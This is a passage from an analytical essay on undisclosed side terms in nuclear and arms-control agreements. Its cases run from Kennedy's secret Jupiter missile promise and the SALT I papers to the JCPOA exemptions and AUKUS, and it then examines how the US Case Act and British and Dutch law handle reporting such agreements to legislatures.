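These motives fit Deeks's list awkwardly. The secrecy did protect the pride of an ally, Turkey, but Turkey was not a party to the deal and was among the governments not told about it. Khrushchev, who was a party, had to look as if he had given in for less than he received. The fear for Robert Kennedy's career belongs under avoiding public opposition. Legality was a smaller problem. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), former Kennedy officials argued that the president had promised nothing that exceeded his own powers or required the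 approval of Congress. That may be right under US law, but the United States had agreements with Turkey and Italy about the missiles, and it had promised Moscow an outcome before either ally consented.

### How the cover story held

Kennedy misled two former presidents on the day Khrushchev backed down. He told Eisenhower that the United States could not get into a deal over Turkey, and told Truman that he had rejected one, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). He then helped two friendly journalists with an article for the Saturday Evening Post, which popularised the line that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested trading missiles, and the article quoted an unnamed official who said he had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like that of Britain and France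 to Hitler in 1938. The historian Gregg Herken found that Kennedy had pencilled the Munich line into the draft himself. Kennedy later wrote to Stevenson that he regretted the "unfortunate fuss", but the letter stopped short of an apology, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022).

Removing the missiles was harder to hide than the promise to remove them. The administration told Turkey and Italy that the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, and that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would replace them. This was true, as Bundy later pointed out, but incomplete. When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked in January 1963 whether there had been a deal with Moscow, Kennedy and McNamara denied it. McNamara and Rusk also denied it to Congress. The National Security Archive (2023) has shown from declassified plans that the US Air Force, whose leaders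 knew nothing of the agreement, dismantled the missiles in April under instructions to make them "unidentifiable".

Many people still guessed that there had been a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that January and reported that "almost everyone" he met believed in one. Some of them pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles. Senator John Stennis was equally sure. But nobody could prove it, and the participants kept denying it. When Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), he cut the explicit reference to the trade. In their 1982 article in Time, the former officials acknowledged a secret assurance but still insisted that it was not a "deal". Sorensen confessed in 1989, almost 26 years after the missiles were removed.

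### Testing the two arguments on the promise

On a strict reading, the promise fails Kant's test, because the Americans had made it valid only if it stayed secret. But the principle that a president may give up outdated missiles to avoid nuclear war would easily pass if made public. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz 2013) quotes secret White House recordings in which Kennedy told his advisers that any "rational man" would think the swap "a very fair trade". A principle that allowed presidents to bargain away an ally's weapons without asking the ally would fail, though it describes the same act. The result of the test therefore depends on how much one thinks Turkey's ignorance mattered.

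The argument from consent is stronger because under it the promise and the denials can be judged separately. Citizens could reasonably accept a public rule that lets a president give a confidential assurance during a nuclear emergency, if he has the authority to give it and discloses it later. It is much harder to imagine them accepting a rule that lets officials deceive Congress for years or damage a colleague's reputation to protect the secret.

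Secrecy and deception are difficult to separate in practice. The withdrawal was visible, so people were bound to ask about it, and refusing to answer would have seemed to confirm the promise. Anyone who defends the secrecy must therefore also defend some deception, or accept that the promise would probably have become public in early 1963.

How much harm disclosing the Jupiter deal would have done depends on whether NATO was really in danger. The Turkish defence minister warned McNamara that losing the missiles would damage confidence in the United States and leave his country with a sense of "aloneness". Italy's leaders widely suspected a deal, but by late January they had still agreed to the removal. Allies can accept a deal they suspect more easily than one that is announced, so this does not prove that Kennedy was wrong in October. But it suggests that the danger to the alliance had shrunk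 within months, long before the denials stopped.

### What the false account taught

Schwarz argues that hiding the trade did lasting harm by reinforcing the belief that firmness and gradually escalating military threats make a successful policy. He holds that the related obsession with credibility led to the American disaster in Vietnam. Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official in the late 1960s, blamed the same myth for a wider reluctance to compromise. In an article excerpted in RealClearHistory's *JFK Didn't Really 'Stare Down' Khrushchev* (2017), he wrote that people came to believe Kennedy had won "without giving an inch", and that later presidents had to live up to a standard nobody had ever met. In Gelb and Gwertzman's interview *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Gelb said that this made it harder to bargain with Iran and the Taliban.

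Vietnam is a weak point in the argument. McNamara, Bundy and Rusk helped lead the United States into that war, and all three knew about the trade, so they cannot have learned from Cuba that Kennedy conceded nothing. The military historian Eliot Cohen has an explanation that fits them better and does not depend on secrecy. He argues that success in Cuba convinced Kennedy's advisers that they had mastered crisis management, and that they then tried to send signals to North Vietnam by carefully controlled bombing. Dobbs (2008) largely accepts this explanation in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara at the Pentagon, also thought that the lessons of the crisis had deeply influenced the war's architects.

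Johnson's case better supports Schwarz and Gelb's argument. He personally selected bombing targets in North Vietnam, and he had never learned how his predecessor settled the crisis. Even so, the secret cannot explain everything. Gelb concedes that Americans had long disliked compromising with enemies, and within a year of the crisis Washington and Moscow concluded a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Sestanovich (2012) disputes Gelb's reading in *Of Myths and Missiles*. The false account probably strengthened an existing preference for toughness, especially among people outside the circle of nine, but it is unlikely to have caused the Vietnam War.

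Some of the nine came to worry about the lesson themselves. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* recalls that Bundy told a Boston audience in the spring after the crisis that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance". By the early 1980s, he and McNamara were alarmed by what they saw as President Reagan's brinkmanship. According to the National Security Archive, they warned the public that nuclear superiority had not resolved the crisis and credited American conventional strength in the Caribbean instead.

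## How undisclosed side terms are written

Negotiators write down most undisclosed terms, but Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles was spoken, and his brother refused to put it on paper. How negotiators come to write such terms affects what the terms do and who learns of them. Some negotiators run out of time and use a side term to fill a gap in the main text. Others move technical detail into a separate paper, leave decisions to a committee that meets after signature, or announce an understanding without publishing it.

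### A gap closed at midnight

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One of these, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A published protocol let the United States have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Each side had to retire one older launcher for every new one above a baseline, which was 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union.

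The value of this bargain depended on which old missiles counted towards the baseline. The Soviet navy had two kinds of ageing submarine that carried three missiles each, which the Americans called H-class (nuclear-powered) and G-class (diesel-powered). On 25 May, the day before the signing, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued in the Kremlin that the missiles on both should count towards the 740. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Leonid Smirnov, a Soviet deputy prime minister, replied that he took this as a joke. Kissinger then showed the Soviets a cable in which senior officials in Washington insisted on a limit of 950 launchers on submarines of any type.

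Smirnov agreed that the 740 included the H-class missiles. The Soviet Union would therefore have to give up 240 old missiles to reach 950 modern ones. It needed 210 replacements to go from 740 to 950, and another 30 to replace the H-class missiles counted in the 740.

That left the G-class, with 60 to 70 missiles. When the talks resumed at half past eleven that night, Kissinger offered a one-sentence compromise. Modern missiles on any submarine would count against a side's total, so the old missiles on the diesel boats would not. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, noticed that the sentence didn't mention the G-class and asked whether that was what it meant. "In fact it means G," said Kissinger. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, asked for a Russian text, but there was none. The Soviets accepted the next day and insisted on signing that evening. The Center for Nonproliferation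 Studies' *SALT I* (1972) reproduces the protocol, which keeps the sentence almost word for word. The sentence does not define a "modern" missile.

Within weeks, both sides had changed their minds about the diesel boats, according to a once-classified State Department history, now public as the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). In June Dobrynin gave Kissinger a reading of the protocol under which the G-class boats would count after all. Moscow had apparently decided it would rather lose those old missiles than dismantle 60 land-based ones. The Americans had wanted the boats counted in May, but now they held the Soviets to the compromise, which Kissinger and Dobrynin confirmed in an "Interpretation" they signed in late July.

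Read literally, the Interpretation allowed the Soviet Union to put a new type of missile on the G-class boats without counting it towards the 950. The midnight sentence was meant to prevent this kind of evasion, so the private text unintentionally weakened the public one. The Soviet Union never used the loophole.

A second private document worked in the opposite direction. In a letter to Brezhnev dated 28 May, Nixon wrote that he had no plans to trade in old Titan missiles for new submarine launchers during the freeze. The public protocol let the United States build up to 710 launchers on 44 submarines, but the letter in effect held it to the 656 launchers and 41 submarines it already had. The bargain seems to predate the letter. On 25 May, Smirnov described the American allowance as 41 submarines "plus three according to the letter", which the Americans would not use. The United States gave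 up little, since its navy had no plans to build the extra submarines, but anyone who read only the protocol would have thought it could build them.

### Who knew about the SALT papers

Kissinger and a few of his staff handled the final bargaining in Moscow while the official SALT delegation was in Helsinki. By Kissinger's account, Nixon was determined that the delegation's leader, Gerard Smith, should not get much credit. The delegation never learned of the July Interpretation. The delegation's absence probably mattered, because it had already caught one serious drafting error. During the summit, Nixon and Kissinger proposed a 15 per cent limit on increases in missile size. Smith's military adviser saw immediately that this would halt the American Minuteman III programme, and Smith got word to Kissinger in time.

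Congress also knew less than the Soviet embassy. On 8 June 1972 Kissinger promised Dobrynin copies of the statements on submarine missiles that the White House was preparing for Congress, and the ambassador had them later that day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A week later Kissinger told a congressional hearing that the Moscow summit had produced "no secret understandings" on arms control. The Interpretation did not yet exist, but Nixon's letter did, and it appears to have been a secret understanding.

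A newspaper revealed both papers in June 1974. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the agreement, argued that Kissinger had secretly given the Soviets an advantage of 124 missiles. He reached that figure by adding the 54 launchers that the Americans would not build to as many as 70 on the G-class boats. He thus counted an American decision not to build launchers as a Soviet gain, and counted obsolete missiles on diesel boats as equal to new American ones.

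Kissinger, by then secretary of state, publicly denied on 24 June that there was any secret agreement, then spent three hours before a Senate subcommittee behind closed doors. According to *Kissinger reveals secret*, a wire report in the Argus, a Californian newspaper, he admitted the loophole to the subcommittee but called it wholly unintentional. He said he had not known of it at first, and that the two governments had closed it only the week before. American negotiators had tried for some time to close it, but the Soviets had been reluctant to change something agreed at a much higher level. Senators now worried about what the United States had given up in return for the correction.

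Kissinger reportedly gave two explanations for the secrecy that are hard to reconcile. Senate sources said he had told them that the documents stayed secret because officials thought them consistent with what they had already announced. But Jackson read reporters a passage, signed by Kissinger, according to which the text had to stay secret because Moscow had not agreed to release it. If the papers had only repeated the public position, publishing them would have done little harm, and an outside reader might have found the mistake two years earlier. The Soviet objection is a better reason, but it doesn't explain why the administration could not have briefed the senators in confidence.

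Jackson accepted that the loophole was an accident. He said his complaint was about "the withholding from the Congress and the American people of a secret agreement". The Reagan Library study largely supports him. It concluded that Kissinger satisfied most critics on the substance, but that the legend of a sell-out persisted and strengthened opponents of arms control.

### Technical detail kept in a separate paper

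The SALT papers were written in haste, but the confidential minute to the Agreed Framework came out of almost four months of negotiation. The United States and North Korea signed the framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and plants that could give it plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for it to receive two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material.

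The published text of the 1994 framework between the United States and North Korea was four pages long. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told reporters that the two sides had also signed a more specific document, a minute that would stay confidential. *U.S. and North Korea Sign Pact to End Nuclear Dispute* (Riding, 1994) reported his assurance that the minute was consistent with the framework and that senior members of Congress could see it in confidence. The delegations that negotiated the framework, led by Gallucci and North Korea's Kang Sok Ju, were therefore also responsible for the minute.

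The four-page framework left a good deal open, and the most important gap concerned inspections by the IAEA, the agency that checks civilian nuclear programmes. North Korea had given the agency a report on all its nuclear material, and inspectors needed to find out whether the report was accurate and complete. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, North Korea did not have to comply fully until "a significant portion" of the reactor project was finished, but it had to do so before key nuclear components were delivered. The framework did not define "a significant portion". Inspectors might get in within a few years if the phrase meant foundations, or wait a decade if it meant two nearly complete power stations.

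A private minute on implementation is an obvious place to settle such a question. Neither government has published the minute, so outsiders cannot check whether it only filled in details of the framework or also changed the balance of the deal. Gallucci's assurance may well have been accurate, but officials had also wrongly believed that the 1972 Interpretation was consistent with the public agreement.

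In December 1995 North Korea signed a supply agreement with KEDO, the international consortium formed to build the reactors. A public annex defined the "significant portion" by listing its stages, including the delivery of turbines and generators for the first reactor. It is not known whether this list matches the minute. The list's publication still weakens the idea that such technical detail is too sensitive to print, though North Korea may have found the detail easier to accept in a commercial document than in a political one.

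At the request of the American representative, the IAEA circulated the main text to all its member states as the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), without the minute. Many of those governments judged North Korea's compliance with its inspection agreement, and they could rely only on the vague wording. The timing of inspections remained contentious. NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, records that the inspections tied to the "significant portion" clause were again at issue in 2002, when diplomats discussed reviving negotiations on the framework.

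Negotiators may have an innocent reason for putting technical detail in a separate document, since heads of delegation want a short text that politicians can read and engineers need a long one. But in 1920 the French and Belgian governments used a similar division to keep the substance of their military accord off the League of Nations' register. The two uses look the same from outside, so it matters whether someone independent of the negotiators can read the separate document.

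### Decisions by a joint body after signature

Negotiators can also publish a complete agreement and let a committee decide later what it means. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set up a Joint Commission of the parties (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China), with the European Union as coordinator. The plan and its annexes were public, but one annex made the commission's work confidential unless the commission decided otherwise. A careful reader in 2015 could therefore have predicted that there would be unpublished decisions, but not their content. These decisions are separate from the IAEA's 2015 arrangements with Iran about the country's past nuclear work.

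The deal took effect on 16 January 2016 (Implementation Day), after the IAEA verified that Iran had met its initial commitments. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that Iran had met some of them only because the commission had secretly granted exemptions beforehand. *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* (Landay, 2016) reports that David Albright, the institute's president and a former international weapons inspector in Iraq, got his evidence from several officials of governments involved in the negotiations.

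*JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) describes different kinds of decisions by the commission. The plan limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, a reactor fuel that a country can enrich further for weapons. The commission excluded uranium in certain solid waste, liquid waste and sludge from this limit. The amount was unknown, but a senior official told the institute that counting it would have put Iran over the limit. The published plan also called for all uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade, to be in fuel elements. The commission disregarded some of this uranium because it was laboratory contamination that the commission judged unrecoverable.

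Another decision let Iran keep operating 19 hot cells that exceeded the plan's size limit of six cubic metres. Hot cells are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. Iran used these to make medical isotopes, but a country can also use large cells to separate small amounts of plutonium. The commission also let Iran store heavy water, a material used in some reactors that produce plutonium, in Oman. This stock did not count towards a limit of 130 tonnes, even though Iran still controlled it and had no buyer for it.

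The term "exemption" covers two different kinds of decision here. The published plan let Iran operate larger hot cells with the commission's approval, but the public did not know that the commission had approved 19 of them. The uranium decision is more troubling because the commission may have changed the limit while appearing to apply it. The plan provided for exemptions for future fuel made in Iran, after a technical working group had checked that nobody could easily convert the fuel back. Albright and Stricker argue that these provisions did not cover material already in the country, and that the commission acted without the working group.

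It is harder to judge how much the change mattered. Albright and Stricker warned that separating uranium from such waste is typically straightforward, and that a government racing for a bomb might make an effort to recover it that would make no sense in peacetime. But they did not know how much uranium was involved, and a few kilograms in sludge would hardly affect the time Iran needed to make a weapon. They had a firmer figure for the uranium left in the pipes and tanks of a closed plant, 100 to 200 kilograms, which was still in dispute in 2016. The commission had not exempted that material on Implementation Day, but the institute feared that it would do so later.

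### The American reply and the later publication

The Obama administration rejected the report. An official quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions* said that Iran had completed every required step, as the IAEA had verified, and had "never" exceeded 300 kilograms. This contradicts the report less directly than it seems to, because the inspectors could only measure Iran's stock against the rules the parties gave them. If the commission decided that uranium in sludge does not count, Iran was under the limit by that definition but might have been over it by the definition a reader would take from the published text.

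By the institute's own account, the administration told Congress about the key decisions in confidence on Implementation Day. The Iranians and the other five governments knew too. In *The Murky Secrecy Surrounding the Iran Nuke Deal*, Mead took this as proof that the secrecy had no policy justification, since it hid the decisions only from the public. He suspected that the administration did not want Americans to see how much it had conceded.

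Mead may be right about the motive, but his argument is hasty. He considered whether Iranian opinion might have been a reason for secrecy and dismissed it because news of a better deal would please Iranians, but there are other possible reasons. A committee that has to settle technical disputes every few months may work better if its members can make concessions without publicity, and a published exemption can become a precedent. Albright and Stricker themselves feared that Iran would use the hot-cell decision to ask for more. These are better reasons for private discussion than for hiding the outcome, and nobody in the administration seems to have explained why the outcome had to stay private for so long.

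A week later, Albright and Stricker complained in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* that many people had chosen sides according to what they already thought of the deal. On 21 December 2016 the IAEA received the commission's decisions, sent on behalf of Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, and published them. They had been secret for almost a year, according to The Weekly Standard's *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*. By then the incoming Trump administration reportedly meant to release them, and leading Democratic senators also supported publication.

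Publication confirmed that the commission had made written decisions about the limits and had withheld them. It did not settle whether those decisions were generous to Iran or just sensible administration. In a later statement to a House committee, Albright credited the new openness to Donald Trump, Congress and pressure from groups like his own, but said much of the key information was still secret. Releasing the decisions caused no obvious harm, which suggests that the commission could have published at least these in January.

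### A political understanding announced but not published

The AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States, used another form, a non-binding understanding alongside a formal agreement. The agreement, on naval nuclear propulsion, was signed on 5 August 2024 and allows Britain and the United States to transfer reactors and nuclear material to Australia for submarines. Two days later President Joe Biden sent it to Congress and wrote that the understanding contained "additional related political commitments".

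Australia tabled the agreement, but not the understanding, in its parliament on 12 August. The published text showed, for example, that Australia must indemnify its partners against liability for nuclear risks from the material and equipment they supply. Critics in Australia asked whether the government had promised to store foreign nuclear waste or to support the United States in a war over Taiwan. Richard Marles, the defence minister, denied that Australia would take its partners' waste, so in the weeks after the signing the public learned mainly what the commitments did not include.

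The three governments negotiated the understanding alongside the agreement, but without its text outsiders cannot tell whether it adds duties, softens them or clarifies a term. It may be routine, since diplomats often write down how they intend to consult one another. Because the understanding is non-binding, the partners had no duty to register it with the United Nations, and Australia's ordinary procedure for examining treaties did not require the government to table it in parliament.

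Announcing the understanding was better than concealing it, because legislators at least knew what to ask for. But the announcement also invited suspicion, much as the Franco-Belgian letters of 1920 had. A short public summary could have listed the subjects of the commitments and confirmed that none changed a duty in the agreement. That would have answered most of the questions without revealing anything about submarine reactors.

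### Has every nuclear agreement had confidential annexes?

The day after the institute published its report on Iran, the analyst Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defended the deal in Foreign Policy. *Jim Walsh Quoted in Foreign Policy Magazine on Iran Deal* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Every nuclear agreement has had confidential annexes." As examples, he said that the text of the 2003 agreement in which Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme had never been made public, and that key provisions of arms control deals with the Soviets had been secret.

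The claim, taken literally, is too strong even for his own examples. If nobody has released the Libyan text, the whole agreement is undisclosed and there is no public document for an annex to accompany. SALT I did have private terms, but they were a letter and an interpretation signed two months later. SALT I also came with many agreed statements, common understandings and unilateral statements that the governments published, so most of its known side documents were public.

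Walsh was speaking to a reporter, so it is fairer to take "confidential annexes" to mean undisclosed terms of any kind. All the agreements described above fit that reading, but they were chosen because they had such terms, so they are not evidence that every other agreement did too. His claim would also be hard to disprove. A government's denial is weak evidence, given what Kissinger told Congress in June 1972, and the lack of a written record may only mean that a promise was oral.

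The claim is least plausible for treaties with many parties. Well over a hundred states have joined the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they joined on the basis of its published text. The original three parties might have had a private understanding, but it could not have reduced their obligations to the others, and a hundred governments would not keep a secret for long. It is more defensible to claim that undisclosed terms are common when two governments, or a handful, bargain over nuclear weapons or technology. The cases support that claim, but they are not enough to calculate what percentage of such agreements have undisclosed terms.

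Even the stronger version would not have answered the institute. Albright and Stricker wanted to know why these particular decisions were secret when the deal itself was public, and a long tradition of secrecy doesn't explain that. SALT I is also an awkward precedent for a defender of the Iran deal. The hidden terms of 1972 were militarily minor, and the administration could have explained them to senators at the time with little embarrassment, but it waited and two years later had to explain both the terms and its silence about them.

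## What legislatures are told

Henry Kissinger could have shown senators the private SALT papers of 1972 without publishing them. A government that does this gives up a little secrecy but lets someone outside the executive compare the private text with the published one. Legislators who find a difference can question officials, refuse money or pass a law. The government also gains some protection from criticism. Senator Jackson's main complaint in 1974 was that Congress had been left out, and he could not have made it if the White House had briefed him.

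### The inquiries behind the Case Act

The Senate's vote on treaties stopped keeping senators well informed about international agreements long before SALT. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) cites a State Department count showing that the United States concluded 702 treaties with the Senate's consent and 11,698 executive agreements without it from 1939 to 1989. In the 1950s, Senators Homer Ferguson and William Knowland proposed that presidents send every executive agreement to the Senate within 60 days. The Senate passed the proposal twice, but the House of Representatives never acted on it.

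The Vietnam War revived the proposal. In 1969 the Senate set up a subcommittee under Stuart Symington to examine American security commitments abroad. It found agreements on military aid and bases that the executive had made without telling Congress. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) describes the law that followed, the Case Act. The act became law on 22 August 1972, about a month after Kissinger and Dobrynin signed their secret Interpretation of SALT I.

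The Case Act required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding agreement other than a Senate-approved treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. But if the president thought that publishing an agreement would harm national security, it went only to the foreign affairs committees of the two houses, under an injunction of secrecy, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023) explains.

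The Act thus gave Congress information but no veto, and Congress usually learned of a commitment only after the country was bound. Members had considered requiring the executive to submit agreements 60 days before they took effect, but did not adopt this rule. Senator Clifford Case, one of the Act's two namesake sponsors, argued that members with a copy of an agreement could at least decide whether it should have been submitted to them as a treaty.

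In 1978 Congress required officials to write down spoken agreements and report them too. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted to remove any incentive to make promises orally, and it wanted to see agreements on sharing intelligence, many of which were oral. It also complained that about a third of the previous year's agreements had arrived late, nearly a quarter of those by more than a year. In 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress barred spending on agreements that the State Department had reported late.

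### What the freedom-of-information requests showed

For decades outsiders could not check how well the executive obeyed the Case Act. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, three law professors, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the one-page memos that the State Department attaches to the agreements it reports. They had to sue, and under a settlement the department gave them 5,689 memos from January 1989 to January 2017. They compared these memos with the agreements in public databases.

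The State Department's online series contained only 31 per cent of the agreements the department had reported to Congress. HeinOnline, a commercial database, had 83 per cent, largely because law librarian Igor Kavass had arranged for the department to send him copies. Department lawyers told the researchers that they trusted HeinOnline more than their own series. Another 605 agreements were in no database at all, and for nearly 300 of them the memos seem to have been the first public sign that they existed. All these agreements were unclassified, and they were undisclosed mostly because publishing them was a chore or because officials thought the public would not be interested.

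The researchers also found agreements that Congress may never have received. HeinOnline had the texts of 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. In a random sample of 92 of these, a fifth were treaties that the Senate had approved, 9 per cent were non-binding and 2 per cent implemented other agreements. Perhaps another fifth were too minor to report, though the researchers had little confidence in that figure. They concluded that well over a thousand agreements should have been reported and apparently were not.

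A missing memo does not prove that Congress was not told about an agreement, however. Hathaway and colleagues had no memo for the 2014 security agreement that kept close to 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan, and later learned that officials had misfiled it. They also had none for a 2008 agreement with Russia on civilian nuclear energy, apparently because it went to Congress before it took effect, and such submissions did not then include a memo. In their data, 80 of 353 agreements on non-proliferation lacked a memo, and some of those may have similar explanations. Either Congress did not receive a great many agreements, or the State Department could not establish what it had sent, and the researchers leave both possibilities open.

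The settlement excluded classified agreements, so the researchers could not examine them. This is a serious limit, since Congress is often the only outside reader such agreements have. The only information about them came from an interview. A State Department lawyer had once discovered that the treaty office had reported no classified agreements to Congress for at least a couple of years. People who had worked there blamed overwork rather than concealment, and the office had only two lawyers at one point in the early 2000s. That explanation is plausible, but the committees apparently did not notice that the reports had stopped.

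The Case Act did not cover non-binding instruments, and no office collected them. To find some, Bradley and colleagues sent requests to more than twenty agencies and sued three departments. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022) records that the executive branch had sometimes refused to give members of Congress the final texts of non-binding instruments with foreign governments.

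### The Act since 2023

Congress rewrote the Case Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect the following September. The current text appears in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. Every month, the secretary of state must send the party leaders in both houses and the two foreign affairs committees the full text of each agreement the government concluded in the previous month, along with its legal authority. The secretary must also list the agreements that took effect. The report is unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the secretary cannot leave out an agreement because it is secret.

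Reporting to Congress now begins when an agreement is signed instead of when it enters into force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), this may give members time to support, oppose or restrict an agreement before it binds the country. An agreement that takes effect on signature still reaches Congress too late for that.

The Act also defines an agreement's "text" to include any annex, side letter or similar paper that the parties made "contemporaneously and in conjunction with" it, and requires a liberal reading of those words. Nixon's letter to Brezhnev about the Titan missiles, written two days after the SALT signing, would almost certainly count today. Papers that the parties write later to implement an agreement may not count. The department must produce those only if the chair or ranking member (the senior member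 from the minority party) of a foreign affairs committee asks in writing, and it then has 30 days to do so.

The public has a weaker claim than Congress. The State Department must put texts and legal authorities on its website within 120 days of their taking effect, with five exemptions:

- agreements that contain classified information, or information that another law protects from disclosure;
- agreements on military operations, exercises, logistics and some other military matters;
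- the terms of certain foreign aid grants;
- papers that mainly set out technical details for a specific project under an agreement already published;
- agreements that another body, such as a treaty's depositary, has published separately.

The exemption for classified information covers any agreement that "contains" such information. Because a side letter is part of the agreement's text, on a literal reading a single classified letter frees the department from publishing even the main agreement. The UN Secretariat's insistence on complete texts has had the same effect. The department may still choose to publish the unclassified part, but it would be better if the law required it to.

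Exempting technical papers makes sense for engineering drawings. But France and Belgium also called their 1920 accord technical, and the "significant portion" clause in the North Korean deal shows how much can depend on a detail. Under the Case Act, a committee can at least obtain such a paper and judge for itself whether it is only technical.

### Non-binding and spoken promises

The amended Act covers only "qualifying" non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of a foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. The officials who judge significance often work for the agency that made the deal. State Department rules list what they should consider, such as whether the text matters to relations with another country, requires a change in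 US law or creates a new risk for the whole nation.

Committee requests are a useful check on officials' judgement because the minority party can make them. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary included the diplomatic notes in the May report. A request need not identify a particular document. The committee rejected that requirement because members would struggle to describe a text they had not seen.

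The definition excludes any non-binding instrument that officials make or carry out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exclusion overrides both ways of qualifying, so even a letter from the chair does not bring such an instrument under the Act. The committee disliked the exclusion but accepted it, at the executive's urging, to get the law passed. It encouraged the armed services and intelligence committees to oversee these instruments instead. They can do so, but the Case Act does not give them a monthly list. This may be the law's most important gap for agreements on dangerous technologies, since defence and intelligence officials are likely to handle many of the details.

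The Act requires officials to write down the substance of a spoken agreement if it is binding, but not if it is non-binding. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act's definition could arguably include non-binding spoken promises, but notes that courts might take the difference in wording as deliberate. The State Department's rules don't seem to address the point.

The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles shows why the distinction between a binding agreement and a political assurance matters. If officials made such a promise today as a binding agreement, they would have to write it down and report it to Congress, presumably in the classified annex, but the Act might not require any record of a political assurance. Kennedy's advisers long denied that the promise was even a deal, so they would probably have called it a political assurance.

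### How well the department complies

The amended Act requires regular audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress. The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covers October 2023 to March 2025. In that time the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress, 90 of them late. One concluded on 4 November 2024 reached Congress about five months later. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that 88 of the 311 were non-binding, so Congress has received many texts that the old rule did not cover.

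The public had to wait longer. The auditors estimated from a sample that about three-quarters of the texts were subject to the publication rule. By July 2025 the department had published 86 per cent of those, but only 53 per cent within the 120-day deadline. It met the deadline for 38 per cent of binding agreements and 78 per cent of non-binding ones.

These figures cover only what the department reported. The department tells agencies to reply to its monthly request if they have a non-binding instrument to submit, so it cannot distinguish an agency with nothing to submit from one that ignored the message. The GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that they had submitted everything, but the department called this unreasonable. The law also requires the department to give its staff a way to report omissions, but it had not properly set one up by May 2026. The auditors could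 therefore measure lateness but had no good way to count agreements that nobody had reported.

Hollis, who used to work in the department's treaty office, says the reason is that people build careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them is thankless. He believes compliance has worsened since the audit period. He was writing in Lawfare, an online publication whose publisher is suing the department, but the complaint in that lawsuit identifies at least nine major agreements missing from the website, including a minerals deal with Ukraine, according to the judge's opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026).

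On 31 August 2026 the court allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge held that a publisher is injured when the government withholds texts that the law makes public. That holding matters because courts have often refused to hear challenges to foreign policy. He has not yet decided whether the department broke the law. Even a victory would help only with agreements that people already know about, like the nine Lawfare could name because journalists had reported on them.

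### Britain and the Netherlands

British law gives Parliament a power over treaties that Congress lacks over most executive agreements, but it gives Parliament less information than Congress receives about other international agreements. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government must give its reasons for proceeding and wait, and the Commons can vote against ratification again.

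The British rule applies only to agreements that are binding under international law. No statute requires ministers to lay a memorandum of understanding before Parliament, or to tell a committee that one exists. If Britain were a party to the plutonium agreement, its ministers could avoid showing Parliament the laboratory exemption by putting it in a memorandum instead of a treaty that needed ratification, even though the exemption would matter just as much. The American test of significance is better in this respect, despite its exclusion for defence and intelligence. Britain could not easily adopt that test now, because the government would first have to locate its memoranda.

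The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve treaties in advance but allows exceptions by statute, and Dutch law has provided for secret treaties. This is more candid than the British system because citizens can read that their government may make such treaties, debate that power, and vote for a party that would abolish it. Dennis Thompson, writing on democratic secrecy, argues for a public rule of this kind. But someone outside the government still has to see each secret treaty to check whether ministers are following the rule.

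### Can a committee that may not speak hold a government to account?

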